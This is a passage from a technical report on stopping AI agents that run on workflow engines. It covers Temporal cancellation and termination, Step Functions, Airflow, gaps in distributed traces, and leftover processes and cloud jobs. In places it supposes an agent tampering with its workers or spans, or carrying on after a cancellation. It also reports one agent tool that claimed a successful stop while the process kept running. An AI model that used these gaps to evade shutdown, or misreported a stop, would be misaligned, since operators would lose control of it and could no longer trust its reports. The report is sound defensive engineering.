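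The main reason to request cancellation first is that an agent's code may be able to stop work that the engine has no record of. For example, the activity in C has the identifier of batch job J and could cancel the job before returning. Temporal doesn't do this automatically, so the developer has to write the cleanup code, often as a *saga*, in which each step comes with an action that reverses it.

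The main reason to terminate is that a cancellation request may have no effect. According to a reply in the forum thread *What's the difference between a terminating a workflow or cancelling it?*, both workflow and activity code can ignore the request by catching the error and carrying on. An agent's loop can easily do this by accident, because many agents catch any error from a tool and pass its text to the model so that the model can try something else. If the loop treats a cancellation the same way, the model may see that its search was cancelled and ask for another one. An agent's loop should therefore check for cancellation before it calls the model again, for example with `isCancellation`, a function in Temporal's TypeScript library that separates cancellations from other errors.

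The cleanup code should make no model calls, because otherwise the agent would keep choosing actions while the operator was trying to stop it. If the operator suspects that the agent has interfered with its workers, termination is a better first step than cancellation, because a cancellation request depends on code that runs on those workers.

The history records who sent either command and why. Giving an incident number as the reason lets a later reader distinguish the shutdown from routine cancellations. A third Temporal command, Workflow Pause, holds a workflow so that someone can resume it later. Pausing may suit an operator who is still deciding what to do, but a paused workflow counts as an outstanding subtask.

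### Running activities find out through heartbeats

A running activity can receive a cancellation only through its heartbeats, so one that sends none normally runs until its function returns. If an activity does send heartbeats, the error it receives can indicate why it should stop. According to Temporal, the message is `TIMED_OUT` if one of the activity's time limits has passed and `NOT_FOUND` if its workflow has closed.

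Even with heartbeats, cancellation can be delayed because Temporal's library doesn't send every heartbeat to the server. According to a reply in the 2021 forum thread *Problems cancelling a running activity from parent workflow*, the library holds heartbeats back for up to 80% of the heartbeat timeout to limit calls to the server, so a shorter timeout makes cancellation faster. One user's activity sent a heartbeat every two seconds and had a 20-second timeout, and the cancellation arrived after about 16 seconds. Temporal's Python sample uses a 30-second timeout, so by the same rule its activity might continue for another 24 seconds.

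An activity can also catch the cancellation and continue. Temporal delivers only one cancellation request to each activity, so sending it again won't help.

An activity appears as cancelled in the history only if its code raises the cancellation error again after cleaning up. If the code returns normally, the history shows ActivityTaskCompleted, and an operator who sees that event after a cancellation request can't tell from its type whether the activity stopped early or did all its work.

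Workflow code can cancel local activities without heartbeats, although an operator's request may not reach that code until the local activity ends.

Temporal's developers are working on a faster method. *Add Nexus worker service for server-to-worker commands* (rkannan82, 2026), merged in April 2026, defines commands that the server can send straight to a worker, starting with cancelling activities. The related server setting was off by default when developers proposed it, and the server would try each command at most three times, so for now it is safer to assume that a tool without heartbeats will not stop.

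### A test of cancellation on Temporal

In July 2026, Khan tested what happens to running activities. The tests used a local development server, with version 1.31.2 of Temporal's server and version 1.30.0 of its Python library. Khan limited every activity to one attempt, so automatic retries could not have caused any effect.

| What Khan did | When the activity's effect occurred |
|---|---|
| Cancelled a blocking activity that sent no heartbeats | after the caller had seen the cancellation |
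| Cancelled the same activity, but with heartbeats | never |
| Let an activity run past its start-to-close timeout | after the caller had seen the timeout |
| Shut down the worker after an activity had completed, then had a new worker replay the whole history | once, before the shutdown |
| Ran an activity in parallel with a wait for human approval | before the human had decided |

The first two rows differ only in the heartbeats, so they are good evidence that heartbeats determine whether a cancellation can stop this kind of activity. In the timeout test, the library's log recorded that the activity completed late, so an operator may find information in worker logs that is missing from the event history. If Khan had left retries on, Temporal could have started a second attempt while the first was still running, and the effect might have occurred twice.

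The approval test matters to an operator who tries to stop an agent by rejecting one of its requests. While one branch waits for approval, parallel branches can keep running, and a rejection cannot undo what they have already done. Khan notes that nothing in Temporal's documentation implies otherwise.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and a local server doesn't have the load or network faults of a large installation. However, Temporal documents that cancellation depends on the activity's cooperation, so the results mostly confirm known behaviour on a recent version. They don't show how often late effects happen in real deployments.

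Khan also tested a possible remedy called SoundGate, a separate program that has to approve each outside effect before it happens. When placed around Temporal's activities, SoundGate held the parallel activity's effect until the human made a decision. After a rejection, it also refused a late attempt to submit the effect again. SoundGate works only if the activity has no other way to act on the outside world.

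### How a stop reaches child workflows

A stop can pass from R to its children in two ways. In the first, R's code can respond to a cancellation request by cancelling the children it started, and the server then sends each child a cancellation request. A's code can do the same for A1 and A2. Every level needs a functioning worker and code that passes the request on.

The other way is the parent close policy, which the server applies once the parent has closed. According to a reply in the forum thread *Parent and child workflow close policy*, the reason the parent closed doesn't matter. Temporal's page on the policy mentions only completion, failure and timeouts, but its more general page on child workflows says the policy applies to any closed parent, which would include a terminated one.

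| Policy | What the server does when the parent closes | Needs a worker? | Effect on the child's own children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate (default) | closes the child | no | the server applies their policies at once |
| Request cancel | sends the child a cancellation request | yes | the child's code may pass the request on; their policies apply once the child closes |
| Abandon | nothing | no | none |

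The default policy can interrupt an orderly cancellation. Suppose R's code passes the request to A and B and then returns immediately. R closes, so the server terminates A and B, possibly in the middle of their cleanup. To prevent this, R's code has to wait until its children have finished. The Go library has the `WaitForCancellation` option for this, and Temporal's TypeScript library has a similar one, `WAIT_CANCELLATION_COMPLETED`. Both are separate from the parent close policy, so a developer has to check two settings for each child.

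For the same reason, the policy "abandon" doesn't necessarily protect C from cancellation. If R's code cancels the part of the program that started C, R can send C a cancellation request whatever C's policy is. But the developer may have written R to avoid this, so an operator who wants to stop C should send C a request directly.

The two routes are easy to confuse. In the forum thread *Canceling Child Workflow Execution*, a user wrote a parent workflow that waited for either a child or a timer. When the timer fired, the child stopped, although the code did not cancel it. The user had not set a parent close policy, so the child had the default. Presumably the parent returned after the timer fired, and the server then terminated the child. The user expected a second parent with similar code to stop its child too, but that child kept running.

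A developer testing a shutdown can tell whether a child was cancelled or terminated by checking its last event. WorkflowExecutionCanceled means the child's code accepted a cancellation request. WorkflowExecutionTerminated means the server closed the child, so the test doesn't show whether the cleanup code works.

If the operator terminates A2, neither route stops the pricing team's forecast, because the forecast is a Nexus operation and parent close policies don't apply to those. If the operator requests cancellation instead, A2's code can cancel the forecast before returning.

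### An order of work

An operator can combine the two commands as follows:

1. Save the current state of every workflow on the list, including its pending activities.
2. Pause the agent's schedules and block new launches.
3. Request cancellation of the root, and then of every workflow that the root's request may not reach.
4. Wait for a fixed time.
5. Terminate whatever is still open, again starting with the root.
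6. List the agent's subtasks again.

Step 1 is necessary because some information is hard to recover later. A describe request shows whether a worker has started an activity and when its last heartbeat arrived. If the workflow closes before the activity does, the event history may never show that the activity started.

In step 2, the operator should block new launches with a stop flag in the launching code and revoke activities' permission to start workflows. Stopping the agent's workers instead would prevent the workflows from handling a cancellation request. The flag has to let cleanup activities through. If the launching code has no such flag, the operator has to either allow new launches during the cleanup or give up the cleanup, in which case they can stop the workers and go straight to step 5.

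Steps 3 and 5 start with the root because a parent may replace a child that stops unexpectedly. If the operator terminated A1 first, A's code would receive an error, and the model might then start another subagent to do the same work.

The waiting time in step 4 depends on the heartbeat timeouts, the cleanup time and the depth of the tree. Suppose the timeouts are 30 seconds and each workflow needs up to a minute to clean up. The activities should receive the cancellation within about 24 seconds. If each parent waits for its children before cleaning up, the three levels of the running example take up to three more minutes, so the operator should wait about three and a half minutes. The organisation should choose this time in advance, because a slow cleanup and an ignored request are hard to tell apart during an incident. If the agent is causing serious harm, the operator may want to skip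 the wait.

The final listing in step 6 can find workflows that started before the block took effect and child workflows that kept running after their parent was terminated.

### What remains in the running example

If the operator terminates R without first requesting cancellation, the server closes R, so the timer can no longer resume R's code. A and B have the default policy, so the server terminates them, and then A1 and A2. The activities in A1 and A2 stop after their next heartbeat reaches the server, if their code accepts the cancellation. This removes 8 of the 14 items.

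The result differs if the operator requests cancellation of R and C. The second column of the table applies if the code at every level passes the request on and waits for its subtasks to stop. The third column shows what remains if the operator then terminates R.

| Item | Only terminate R | Request cancellation of R and C | Then terminate R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | stopped | open, waiting for B | stopped |
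| R's timer | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| A, A1 and A2 | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Activities in A1 and A2 | stopped after a heartbeat | stopped after a heartbeat | stopped |
| B | stopped | open, waiting for its activity | stopped |
| B's activity | running | running | running |
| C and its activity | running | stopped | stopped |
| W, P and J | running | running | running |
| **Items stopped** | **8 of 14** | **8 of 14** | **10 of 14** |

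W, P and J continue in every case because they are outside the task tree, although good cleanup code could have stopped some of them.

The first two columns have the same total, but cancellation leaves a more useful record. B stays open while it waits, so a list of open workflows still shows its activity as pending. After a termination, B is closed and its activity drops off that list, even though the activity's code is still running. This activity has already started W, and it could start another workflow after the operator believes that B has stopped. (In the 2021 thread about heartbeats, a completed workflow still showed a pending activity, so the display may depend on the version.)

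In *Activities still running after workflow is terminated*, a developer terminated a workflow whose activity wrote log messages in an endless loop, and the messages continued. The developer had expected the activity to stop, as child workflows do.

The histories don't show which activities have stopped either. After the termination, the histories of A1, A2 and B each contain a request for an activity but no event that closes it, because the server doesn't add the activity's later events to a closed workflow. The operator has to use the state saved in step 1, which shows that the activity in B had never sent a heartbeat, and then look at the worker that was running it. When the activity ends, the worker can't deliver the result, and the worker's log may contain a warning about this. To stop the activity sooner, the operator can end the worker process, but this also interrupts any other activities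 in that process.

### Stopping an execution in Step Functions

AWS Step Functions provides the *StopExecution* command to stop an execution. The caller gives the execution's identifier and can add an error code and a cause of up to 32,768 characters. Because an execution has no workflow code that could respond to the command, stopping it is more like termination than a cancellation request, and any cleanup has to happen elsewhere.

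What happens to work that the execution has started depends on how it was waiting for that work. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* describes three patterns:

| Pattern | How long the state waits | What happens when someone stops the execution |
|---|---|---|
| Request response | until the other service replies to the request | the job continues |
| Run a job (`.sync`) | until the job finishes | AWS tries to cancel the job |
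| Callback | until an outside system returns a token | AWS describes no attempt to stop the outside system |

Suppose R is a Standard execution that started A and B with `.sync` and C with request response. When the operator stops R, AWS calls StopExecution for A and B. If A started A1 and A2 with `.sync`, AWS then calls StopExecution for them too. C continues, like a Temporal child with the policy "abandon". AWS also tries to cancel a batch job such as J if a state submitted it with `.sync`. If the state used request response, the operator has to find J and cancel it separately.

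AWS promises only a best-effort attempt to cancel a `.sync` task. The attempt can fail if there is a temporary outage or if the parent's role (its set of permissions) doesn't allow the call. To cancel a nested execution, the role needs the `states:StopExecution` permission. AWS includes this in its sample policy for parents that wait for their children, but not in the one for parents that don't.

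A developer can also grant the permission incorrectly. Permission to start an execution must name a state machine, while permission to stop one must name an execution. AWS warns that a policy combining the two is valid JSON but doesn't work. A parent may start children for months before anyone needs to stop one, so the developer should test the permission by stopping a parent and checking that its children have stopped too.

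AWS makes the same attempt when one branch of a parallel state fails and the others have to stop. An execution that failed by itself can therefore leave jobs running, so the operator should check its `.sync` tasks too.

Lambda functions do not support `.sync`. If a state is waiting for a Lambda function when the operator stops the execution, the function will probably keep running until it returns or reaches its own time limit.

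StopExecution doesn't work on Express workflows, so the operator has to wait for them to end. They also can't use `.sync`, so AWS will not try to cancel the jobs they have started. After stopping a Standard execution, the operator should withdraw the permission to redrive it.

### Marking a run as failed in Airflow

In Airflow, a person stops work by marking a task or a whole DAG run as failed in the web interface or through the API, which changes the state in the database. The worker running the task checks this state regularly and normally ends the task's process when it finds the change. The task may therefore keep running for a short time after it is marked as failed.

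Marking the whole run as failed is usually safer than marking one task. Developers can set some tasks to run when an earlier task fails, for example to send an alert, so marking a single task might start more work. A run started by TriggerDagRunOperator has its own row, and Airflow does not appear to have an equivalent of the parent close policy, so the person stopping the agent has to mark each triggered run separately.

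When Airflow stops a task, it is supposed to run the task's `on_kill` method, if there is one. A task that submits a cloud job can use this method to cancel the job. Airflow also tries to remove extra processes that a task started, and one of its test programs checks that it does this when it kills the task. Temporal leaves such processes to the activity's code.

But `on_kill` doesn't always run. In a bug report for version 3.0.1, hendricjabs says that Airflow didn't call the method when they stopped a running task from the web interface. The method also can't run if the operating system kills the process, which Apache Airflow says can happen when a task uses too much memory. A deferred task has no worker process to run the method, and Airflow's developers have worked on a similar one for the code that does the waiting. Because this behaviour varies by version, the organisation should test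 a shutdown with a real cloud job and check with the cloud provider that the job has ended.

A task's final state can also be misleading. According to Apache Airflow's *AIP 97 Disruption Readiness*, when a DAG run exceeds its time limit, Airflow marks the tasks still running as skipped instead of failed. Someone reading the record later might assume that a skipped task never started, although it may have run for hours and submitted jobs before Airflow stopped it.

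## Comparing the engine's record with distributed traces

An organisation that runs agents may already collect *distributed traces*, which developers use to find slow or failing calls. Each trace consists of timed records called *spans*. Temporal's *Observability* explains that tracing can show a workflow and its activities, Nexus operations and child workflows. This resembles the list an operator needs for a shutdown, but work that is still running may be missing from the trace store because a program normally sends a span only after the work has ended.

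### How a program produces a trace

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for tracing, with free libraries that implement it. Suppose the activity in C submits the batch job J by sending a web request to the cloud provider, and the activity's code uses one of these libraries:

1. Before the request goes out, the library creates a span with a name, a start time and a random ID. The span gets the same trace ID as the span for C's activity and records that span as its parent. (Without a parent, the library would generate a new trace ID.)
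2. The library adds the trace ID and the new span's ID to the request's headers. If the provider's software also uses tracing, its spans can continue the same trace.
3. When the response arrives, the library ends the span and records the time.
4. The library puts the finished span in a queue in the program's memory and later exports it, which means sending it to the trace store.
5. The trace store groups all spans that have the same trace ID.

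The activity doesn't need the span. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for these libraries, lets ordinary program code write to a span but not read from it, because programs are not supposed to base their logic on span data. If the trace store is down, C's activity still submits J, and the missing span may go unnoticed. By contrast, if Temporal's server cannot store R's request for a child workflow, the child doesn't start.

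### Spans for unfinished work

OpenTelemetry requires each library to include two components for exporting spans, and both export only finished spans. The simple processor exports each span as soon as it ends. The batch processor sends spans in groups, by default every five seconds or sooner. If an activity runs for six hours, its span will be missing from the trace store during that time. If the worker crashes before the activity ends, the span never arrives. *Visibility Challenge*, a proposal from an OpenTelemetry discussion, describes this problem and suggests exporting incomplete spans periodically.

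arminru (2019) proposed letting OpenTelemetry export spans that had started but not ended, but its built-in processors still don't do this. Developers can add it themselves, because the specification provides a hook that runs when a span starts. Newberg (2024), a co-founder of the mobile monitoring company Embrace, describes how the company created snapshots of spans in progress. G-Research publishes an add-on for .NET programs that supports partial spans. An organisation that wanted to rely on traces during a shutdown would need something similar in every program its agents use.

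Short calls inside a long activity are easier to see. If C's activity submits J through a web request and then waits six hours, the request's span probably ends within a second or two and reaches the trace store a few seconds later. Its parent ID refers to the span for C's activity, which is not in the store yet. An operator can search for spans whose parents are missing, since a missing parent is either still running or lost.

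### How Temporal times its spans

A workflow is harder to trace than a web request. According to Temporal, OpenTelemetry requires a program to finish a span where it started, but a workflow may finish on a different machine. Temporal's Ruby library therefore immediately closes any span that workflow code creates, and doesn't create it again during replay.

| Span | What creates it | When it ends |
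|---|---|---|
| StartWorkflow | the client that requests the workflow | when the start request finishes |
| RunWorkflow | workflow code, in its first task | immediately |
| StartActivity | workflow code, when it requests an activity | immediately |
| RunActivity | the worker, for each attempt at the activity | when the attempt ends |
| CompleteWorkflow | workflow code, in its last task | immediately |

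Closing these spans early helps with a shutdown, because a record of the launch can reach the trace store within seconds. If the store has a RunWorkflow span for A but no CompleteWorkflow span, A may still be running. But the CompleteWorkflow span may also have been lost on the way to the store, or someone may have terminated A, which gives A's code no chance to create a final span.

Timers may leave no span. Temporal's sample Ruby workflow sleeps for ten seconds before it runs an activity, and the sample trace has no entry for the sleep. A crash can also change how spans are nested. If the worker fails during the sleep in the same sample, the later spans appear directly under StartWorkflow instead of RunWorkflow, because the second worker doesn't recreate the RunWorkflow span.

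Temporal's other libraries behave differently:

- In Python, the older tracing feature has no way to create a long-running span. A newer, experimental plugin gives spans inside a workflow accurate durations. This is better for finding slow steps, but a span with an accurate duration can't be complete until the step ends.
- In Go, Temporal's *OpenTelemetry v2 integration* passes trace IDs between programs by default but creates spans for Temporal's own operations only if the developer turns on `AddTemporalSpans`. A developer who uses a standard OpenTelemetry tracer in workflow code may also get duplicate spans after a replay.
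- A reply in the forum thread *Open telemetry context propagation* explains that many developers end their custom workflow spans immediately, because a span left open may never close.

An operator therefore has to know which library and settings the agent used before drawing conclusions from a missing span.

### How spans get lost

The batch processor's queue holds 2,048 spans by default, and spans are dropped once it is full. The library cancels an export that takes longer than 30 seconds. If the trace store stopped responding, a worker that finished 100 spans a second would fill the queue in about 20 seconds. The exporter may retry a failed request, but once it reports a failure, the specification requires the library to drop that batch.

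Killing a worker also destroys the spans in its queue. Temporal tells Go developers to shut down the tracing library before the process exits so that the library can send the remaining spans. An operator who has to stop a worker during an incident should do the same if there is time.

Sampling deliberately removes far more spans. According to *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025), Alibaba's e-commerce platform produces between 18.6 and 20.5 pebibytes of trace data a day, and storing that much is expensive. With *head sampling*, the library decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it, and passes the decision along with the trace ID. With *tail sampling*, programs export everything, and the tracing system later discards some of it.

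OpenTelemetry keeps every trace by default, but many organisations configure it to keep fewer. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) reports that Jaeger, a widely used tracing system, kept 0.1% of traces by default at the time, and that some production systems kept as few as 0.001%.

The criteria for keeping spans usually suit debugging better than stopping an agent. *Trace Sampling 2.0* cites a study of Alibaba's traces in which only 10% of spans were critical for diagnosing performance problems. Starting a subagent is normally quick and successful, so a sampler that favors slow or failed calls may well discard the span that records it, even though an operator trying to stop the agent needs that span as much as any other.

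Two calculations illustrate how sampling and accidental loss affect a list of subtasks. The rates are made up.

Sampling can leave an operator with no trace of the run they need to stop. Suppose an organisation keeps 10% of its traces, chosen at random when each trace begins, and each agent run is one trace. About 90% of runs then have no stored trace, though the rest may have complete ones.

Suppose the organisation keeps every trace but accidentally loses 1% of spans, each independently of the others. If an agent launches 100 subtasks and each launch produces one span, the probability that all 100 spans arrive is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To get a complete list in 99% of runs, the organisation would have to reduce the loss to about one span in 10,000.

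In practice, losses are probably not independent, since a full queue or a failed export can lose hundreds of spans at once. For the same average loss, more runs would then have complete traces, but the others would have larger gaps.

No published study seems to measure how often production systems lose spans by accident. The nearest figure comes from *Mint* (2024), which examined trace queries at Alibaba over 30 days and found that, on average, 27.17% failed because sampling had discarded the trace. This is the rate of failed queries rather than missing spans, so it can't replace the 1% in the calculation. It is still relevant to an operator, who would also be searching for a particular trace after the sampling decision.

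An organisation can make its traces much more complete by keeping every trace from its agents and making exports more reliable. In Go, for example, OpenTelemetry's *batch_span_processor.go* has a `BlockOnQueueFull` option, which makes the program wait for space in the queue instead of dropping spans. However, a slow trace store can then slow down the agent. The queue is also in memory, so a crash can still lose spans for work that has already begun.

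### What traces can add

Traces are most useful for work that the engine doesn't control. If a tool calls an internal service, which then starts a job through another service, the event history contains only the tool's activity. A trace can include both services if each one uses tracing and passes on the trace ID.

The table compares the two records for the running example while all 14 items are outstanding. It assumes that the organisation keeps every span, that R's workers time their spans as in Ruby, and that tracing covers every Temporal client and web request, including the client that started R.

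| Item | Engine's record | Trace store |
|---|---|---|
| R, A, B, C, A1, A2 | six workflows, with links between parents and children | short spans from their first tasks |
| R's timer | TimerStarted event | nothing |
| Four activities | pending activities | StartActivity spans |
| Workflow W | a workflow with no parent | StartWorkflow span in R's trace |
| Cloud batch job J | no entry of its own | span for the request that submitted it |
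| Background process P | nothing | nothing, unless the developer adds a span |
| **Items found** | **12 of 14** | **12 of 14** |

The totals are the same, but the trace store lacks the timer and the engine lacks J. An operator who uses both can find 13 of the 14 items, all except P. The developer could make P visible by creating a span when the tool launches it.

The trace also connects W to R, which the engine's parent fields do not. When B's activity starts W, the new span gets R's trace ID. An operator may be able to find this connection without the spans, by comparing the trace IDs in the event histories of W and R. Temporal stores trace information in workflow headers, under the key `_tracer-data`, and warns that these headers can become part of the event history. The comparison should work even if sampling has discarded the trace, because the library assigns the trace ID before sampling.

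Matching trace IDs don't prove that R started W. If a web request started both R and an unrelated job, they might all share one trace ID. The operator should look at the parent span, or at the code that made the call, before cancelling anything.

Traces can also fill two gaps in a Temporal history. The history has only one started event for an activity that took several attempts, but the Ruby library creates a RunActivity span for each attempt, so a trace may show when each failed attempt ran. If the operator terminates B while its activity is running, B's history won't record when the activity ends, but the worker should still export the RunActivity span once the function returns. That span would be evidence that the attempt has ended. If no span arrives, the activity may still be running, or the worker may have lost the span.

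This evidence comes from the worker, so an agent that can interfere with the worker could suppress spans or send false ones.

### Why a trace cannot cancel anything

An operator can't use a trace, even a complete one, to stop the work it describes. Programs send spans to the trace store but don't receive instructions from it. A span ID identifies a record of the work, and no command accepts that ID to cancel the work.

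An engine's IDs differ from a trace's because the engine also assigns the work. In *Standalone Activities*, Prasek (2026) explains that each standalone activity has a stable ID that a user can use to check its status, cancel it or terminate it. Prasek contrasts this with a "best-effort projection assembled from Worker event streams", which is also a reasonable description of a trace. The article promotes Temporal's own product, and a running activity may ignore a cancellation, but the operator can at least send the request to the engine.

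A span can still contain an ID that another system accepts. Temporal's Python library adds the workflow ID and run ID to the spans that workflow code creates, so an operator can copy those IDs into a cancellation request. A developer could add the provider's job ID to the span that records J's submission, or P's machine name and process ID to a span that records P's launch. The operator would then know which job or process to stop, but would still need the right command and permission in the system that runs it.

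### Which record to use, and what to do when they disagree

| Purpose | Engine's record | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| List what the agent started through the engine | reliable for ordinary activities and child workflows while the record lasts | incomplete after sampling or loss |
| See what is running now | yes, as far as the engine knows | mostly by inference from missing spans |
| Find pending timers | yes | normally no |
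| Find calls made inside a tool | only if the input or result mentions them | yes, if the code uses tracing |
| Find work outside the engine | no, or without a link to the agent | yes, if the code uses tracing |
| Examine failed attempts | attempt number and last failure | potentially a span for each attempt |
| Cancel work | yes, though running code may continue | no |

An operator can start with the engine's list and add to it from traces, matching entries by workflow ID and run ID where the spans contain them. An item that appears in only one record should stay on the list until someone has checked it.

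A span without an engine record suggests that the work ran outside the engine. The operator should first rule out other explanations. The engine may have deleted an old record, the work may belong to another namespace, or the span may come from a local activity whose result has not reached the server. If none of these applies, the operator should find out which system received the call and whether anything is still running there.

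An engine record without a matching span suggests lost telemetry, but sampling may have dropped the trace, or the activity may still be running and have no finished span to send. The missing span is no reason to remove the item, because the engine's record doesn't depend on tracing.

The library may also never have created the span. According to a reply in the forum thread *Fix Workflow level OTLP tracing with Python workers*, Temporal's Python library by default creates no workflow spans if a schedule, the command line or a client without tracing started the workflow. In another thread, *Cron/Scheduled workflow and opentelemetry tracing interceptor*, a user who started workflows from a schedule saw only the RunActivity spans.

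If none of these explanations fits, the operator should find out which worker the missing spans would have come from and when the gap began. The same fault may also have removed spans for outside work such as J, and the engine's record can't replace those. For the period of the gap, the operator has to check the cloud accounts and machines that the agent could use, even if the traces show no calls to them.

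## Stopping work started outside the engine and deciding when nothing is left

After the operator has cancelled and then terminated the task tree, four of the 14 items are still running: B's activity, workflow W, background process P and batch job J. The operator should stop B's activity first, by ending its worker process, so it can't start another workflow like W.

W, P and J each ended up outside the task tree in a different way. A fourth kind of outside work, a task given to a remote agent, does not occur in the running example.

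| How the work escaped | Example | Where to look | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine runs it but has no parent on record | W | the engine's own lists | the engine's commands |
| A tool left a process running | P | the worker's machine | the operating system |
| A cloud provider accepted a job | J | the provider's list of jobs | the provider's cancel command |
| A remote agent accepted a task | none | the remote agent's task status | a request that the remote agent may not carry out |

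### Recorded work without a parent

W is the easiest of the three to stop, because Temporal runs it and accepts the usual commands for it. The hard part is knowing that W belongs to the agent, and a label or shared trace ID can help with that. W may have children and timers of its own, so the operator should then repeat the listing procedure with W as the root and cancel that tree like any other.

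A schedule also has no parent. Deleting it prevents future starts but does not stop workflows it has already started, so the operator has to cancel those separately.

Standalone activities, which a client starts without a workflow, have no parent either. Temporal's *Standalone Activity* describes the feature, which was in public preview in 2026 and needs server version 1.31.0 or later. Temporal suggests it for jobs such as sending an email or syncing data, which an agent's tools might well do. Standalone activities have their own set of IDs. The operator can list them with `temporal activity list`, filtered by type, status or task queue, and stop them with `temporal activity cancel` or `temporal activity terminate`.

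A few details can mislead an operator who is checking for standalone activities:

- The count command includes completed and failed activities unless the operator filters by status.
- The same function can run inside a workflow or on its own without any change to its code, so a function name in a worker's log does not show which list to search.
- A developer can tell Temporal to ignore the function's return value and wait for another program to report the result. The activity can then be open although no worker is running it.
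- Temporal retries standalone activities by default, so killing the worker may only lead to another attempt.

The developer can prevent work like W by having workflow code start everything. B's activity would return a request for W, and B's code would then start W as a child. But this works only if all the code follows the rule. A worker connects to the server to receive tasks, and its credentials may also allow it to start workflows. If the agent can run its own code in the worker process, it may be able to use those credentials.

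The platform in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* enforces such a rule on model-written code. The code runs in a container (an isolated environment for programs) without a network connection or provider credentials. It can reach anything outside the container only through one function, which passes each call to an external broker. The broker checks whether the job has permission. Before the code runs, a program also checks it for forbidden commands. If that check misses one, the container still prevents the code from reaching a provider directly.

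### Processes left behind by a tool

Every Linux process has a parent, but the link lasts only until the parent exits. Suppose A1's activity started a shell, the shell started P in the background, and the shell then exited. The kernel gives P a new parent, usually the machine's first process, *init*, so P's parent field no longer connects it to A1.

*MemMux* (2026), which presents a tool for running several coding agents on one machine, measured what remains when a launcher kills only the agents' main processes. Each agent had one child process. In tests with one agent and with ten, every child was still running ten seconds after the kill, and the ten children together held 303 MiB of memory. Closing the same agents through tmux, a widely used terminal program, left nothing running, so preventing this kind of leftover doesn't require special agent software.

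A process that detaches from its agent is harder to find. In another test, an intermediate process started a child and exited, so init became the child's parent. The tool detects such a child only if an earlier check found it under the agent, so it never reports a child that detaches before the first check, however long the child runs.

Widely used coding agents have a related problem. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how three of them stop a background task. A script replaced the language model and issued each program's own tool calls, so the results do not depend on a model's behavior.

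| Program | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.289 | reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running under init |
| Codex CLI 0.160.0 | stopped the task by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session |
| Gemini CLI 0.62.0 | could list background processes but had no tool to stop them; its IDs referred to a wrapper shell instead of the process itself |

Each program behaved the same way in all five runs, and the researchers judged the results by the state of the container rather than by what the programs reported. They also found that Claude Code and Gemini CLI leave background processes behind. The experiment tested the tools, so it doesn't show how often agents leave processes running in everyday use, but it is a good reason for an operator to check the machine even when the agent's software reports a successful stop.

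An agent's own scheduler needs a separate check. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a scheduled task in Claude Code was still there when a session resumed, although it did not run during the 200 seconds they watched.

To find P, the operator first needs to know which machine it runs on. The state saved before the cancellation may identify the worker that ran A1's activity. On that machine, P is much easier to find if the tool has marked its processes. For example, the tool could start every command with the environment variable `AGENT_ROOT=study-17`, which child processes normally inherit. Li and colleagues warn that Linux records a process's environment as it was when the process started its current program, so the tool has to set the marker before the launch. They also advise against identifying a process by how recently it started, because the agent's own commands may be newer.

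Finding no marker is weaker evidence, since a program can clear its environment before it starts another. Repeated scans can also miss short-lived processes. In one experiment, Li and colleagues' scans missed one of 15 such helper processes.

Stopping P by its process ID would leave any children of P running. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that sends SIGTERM, a request to exit, to a task's whole *process group*, waits five seconds, and then forcibly kills any processes that remain. However, a process can leave its group, and it would then not receive the signal. A *control group*, another Linux feature, is harder to leave. New processes start in their parent's control group, and the kernel can kill everything in it with one command.

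A developer can prevent leftover processes like P by running each tool in a container that ends with the activity. If the container has its own process list, the kernel kills every other process in it when the first one ends. P would then have died as soon as A1's activity finished, whatever its parent was.

However, a separate service on the machine often runs the containers, so a container may keep running after the worker fails. Each container therefore needs a time limit and a label that links it to the agent. Some tools also need a process to survive between calls, such as a test server for a website the agent is building. The developer would then have to give the whole agent one container and end it when the agent stops. Neither arrangement affects a job that a cloud provider has already accepted.

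### Jobs at a cloud provider

To stop J, the operator needs its identifier. C's activity received the identifier from the provider and may have attached it to a heartbeat. If it did, the identifier is in the state saved before the cancellation. If not, the operator can search the provider's list of jobs by label, start time or the account that submitted them.

The provider may accept a cancel command before J has stopped, so the operator should check J's status until it is final. J may also have started other jobs or machines, which the operator should cancel and check in the same way.

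C's activity can lose the identifier if it fails after starting the job but before returning. The platform described in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* carries out a new call before storing its record. If the platform crashed between the two steps, a paid job could be running with no record of it. Temporal has the same gap if the activity gets the identifier from the provider, because the server stores an activity's result only after the activity returns.

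The developer can close much of this gap by choosing J's identifier in advance. C's workflow code constructs a name such as `study-17-C-job-1` and passes it to the activity as input, and the activity uses it as the job's name or label. The input is part of the ActivityTaskScheduled event, so the history contains J's name before the provider has heard of J. If the worker crashes, the result depends on when the identifier was stored:

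| Moment of the crash | Does J exist? | Identifier stored after the call | Identifier stored before the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request leaves the worker | no | nothing to look up | the provider finds no job with that name |
| While the request is on its way | possibly, now or later | nothing to look up | a lookup can find J once it exists |
| After the provider has accepted J, before the server has the result | yes | nothing to look up | a lookup finds J |
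| After the server has the result | yes | a lookup finds J | a lookup finds J |

This only works if the provider lets its customers choose a name or label and search by it. To prevent duplicates, the provider also has to recognise a repeated identifier. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a platform for running agents and is unrelated to Temporal's Nexus operations, gives some evidence on both points. In a test that interrupted workers, recording each action under a stable identifier reduced duplicate writes from six per task to none and added an average of 0.933 seconds when nothing failed. In a separate test, the crash came after an action had taken effect but before the platform had recorded its completion. The platform's records could not show whether the action had taken effect, so the resource itself also had to recognise the identifier.

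### When a launch call times out

Suppose C's activity asks the provider to start J and gets no answer within 30 seconds. The request may have been lost, in which case J will never exist. The provider may have started J, but its response was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, and J will start later. The activity can't tell these cases apart.

If a lookup by name finds J, the operator can cancel it. If the lookup finds nothing, J could still start a moment later.

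A program recovering from a crash would normally resend the request with the same identifier. A provider that recognises repeats then returns the job if it already exists, or starts it if it doesn't. An operator shutting down an agent should not resend the request, because that could start the job they are trying to prevent.

It is better to withdraw the credentials behind the request, wait, and look again. This resolves the doubt only if the provider checks credentials when it processes a request, or limits how long a request can wait. Otherwise, the operator has to list J as uncertain.

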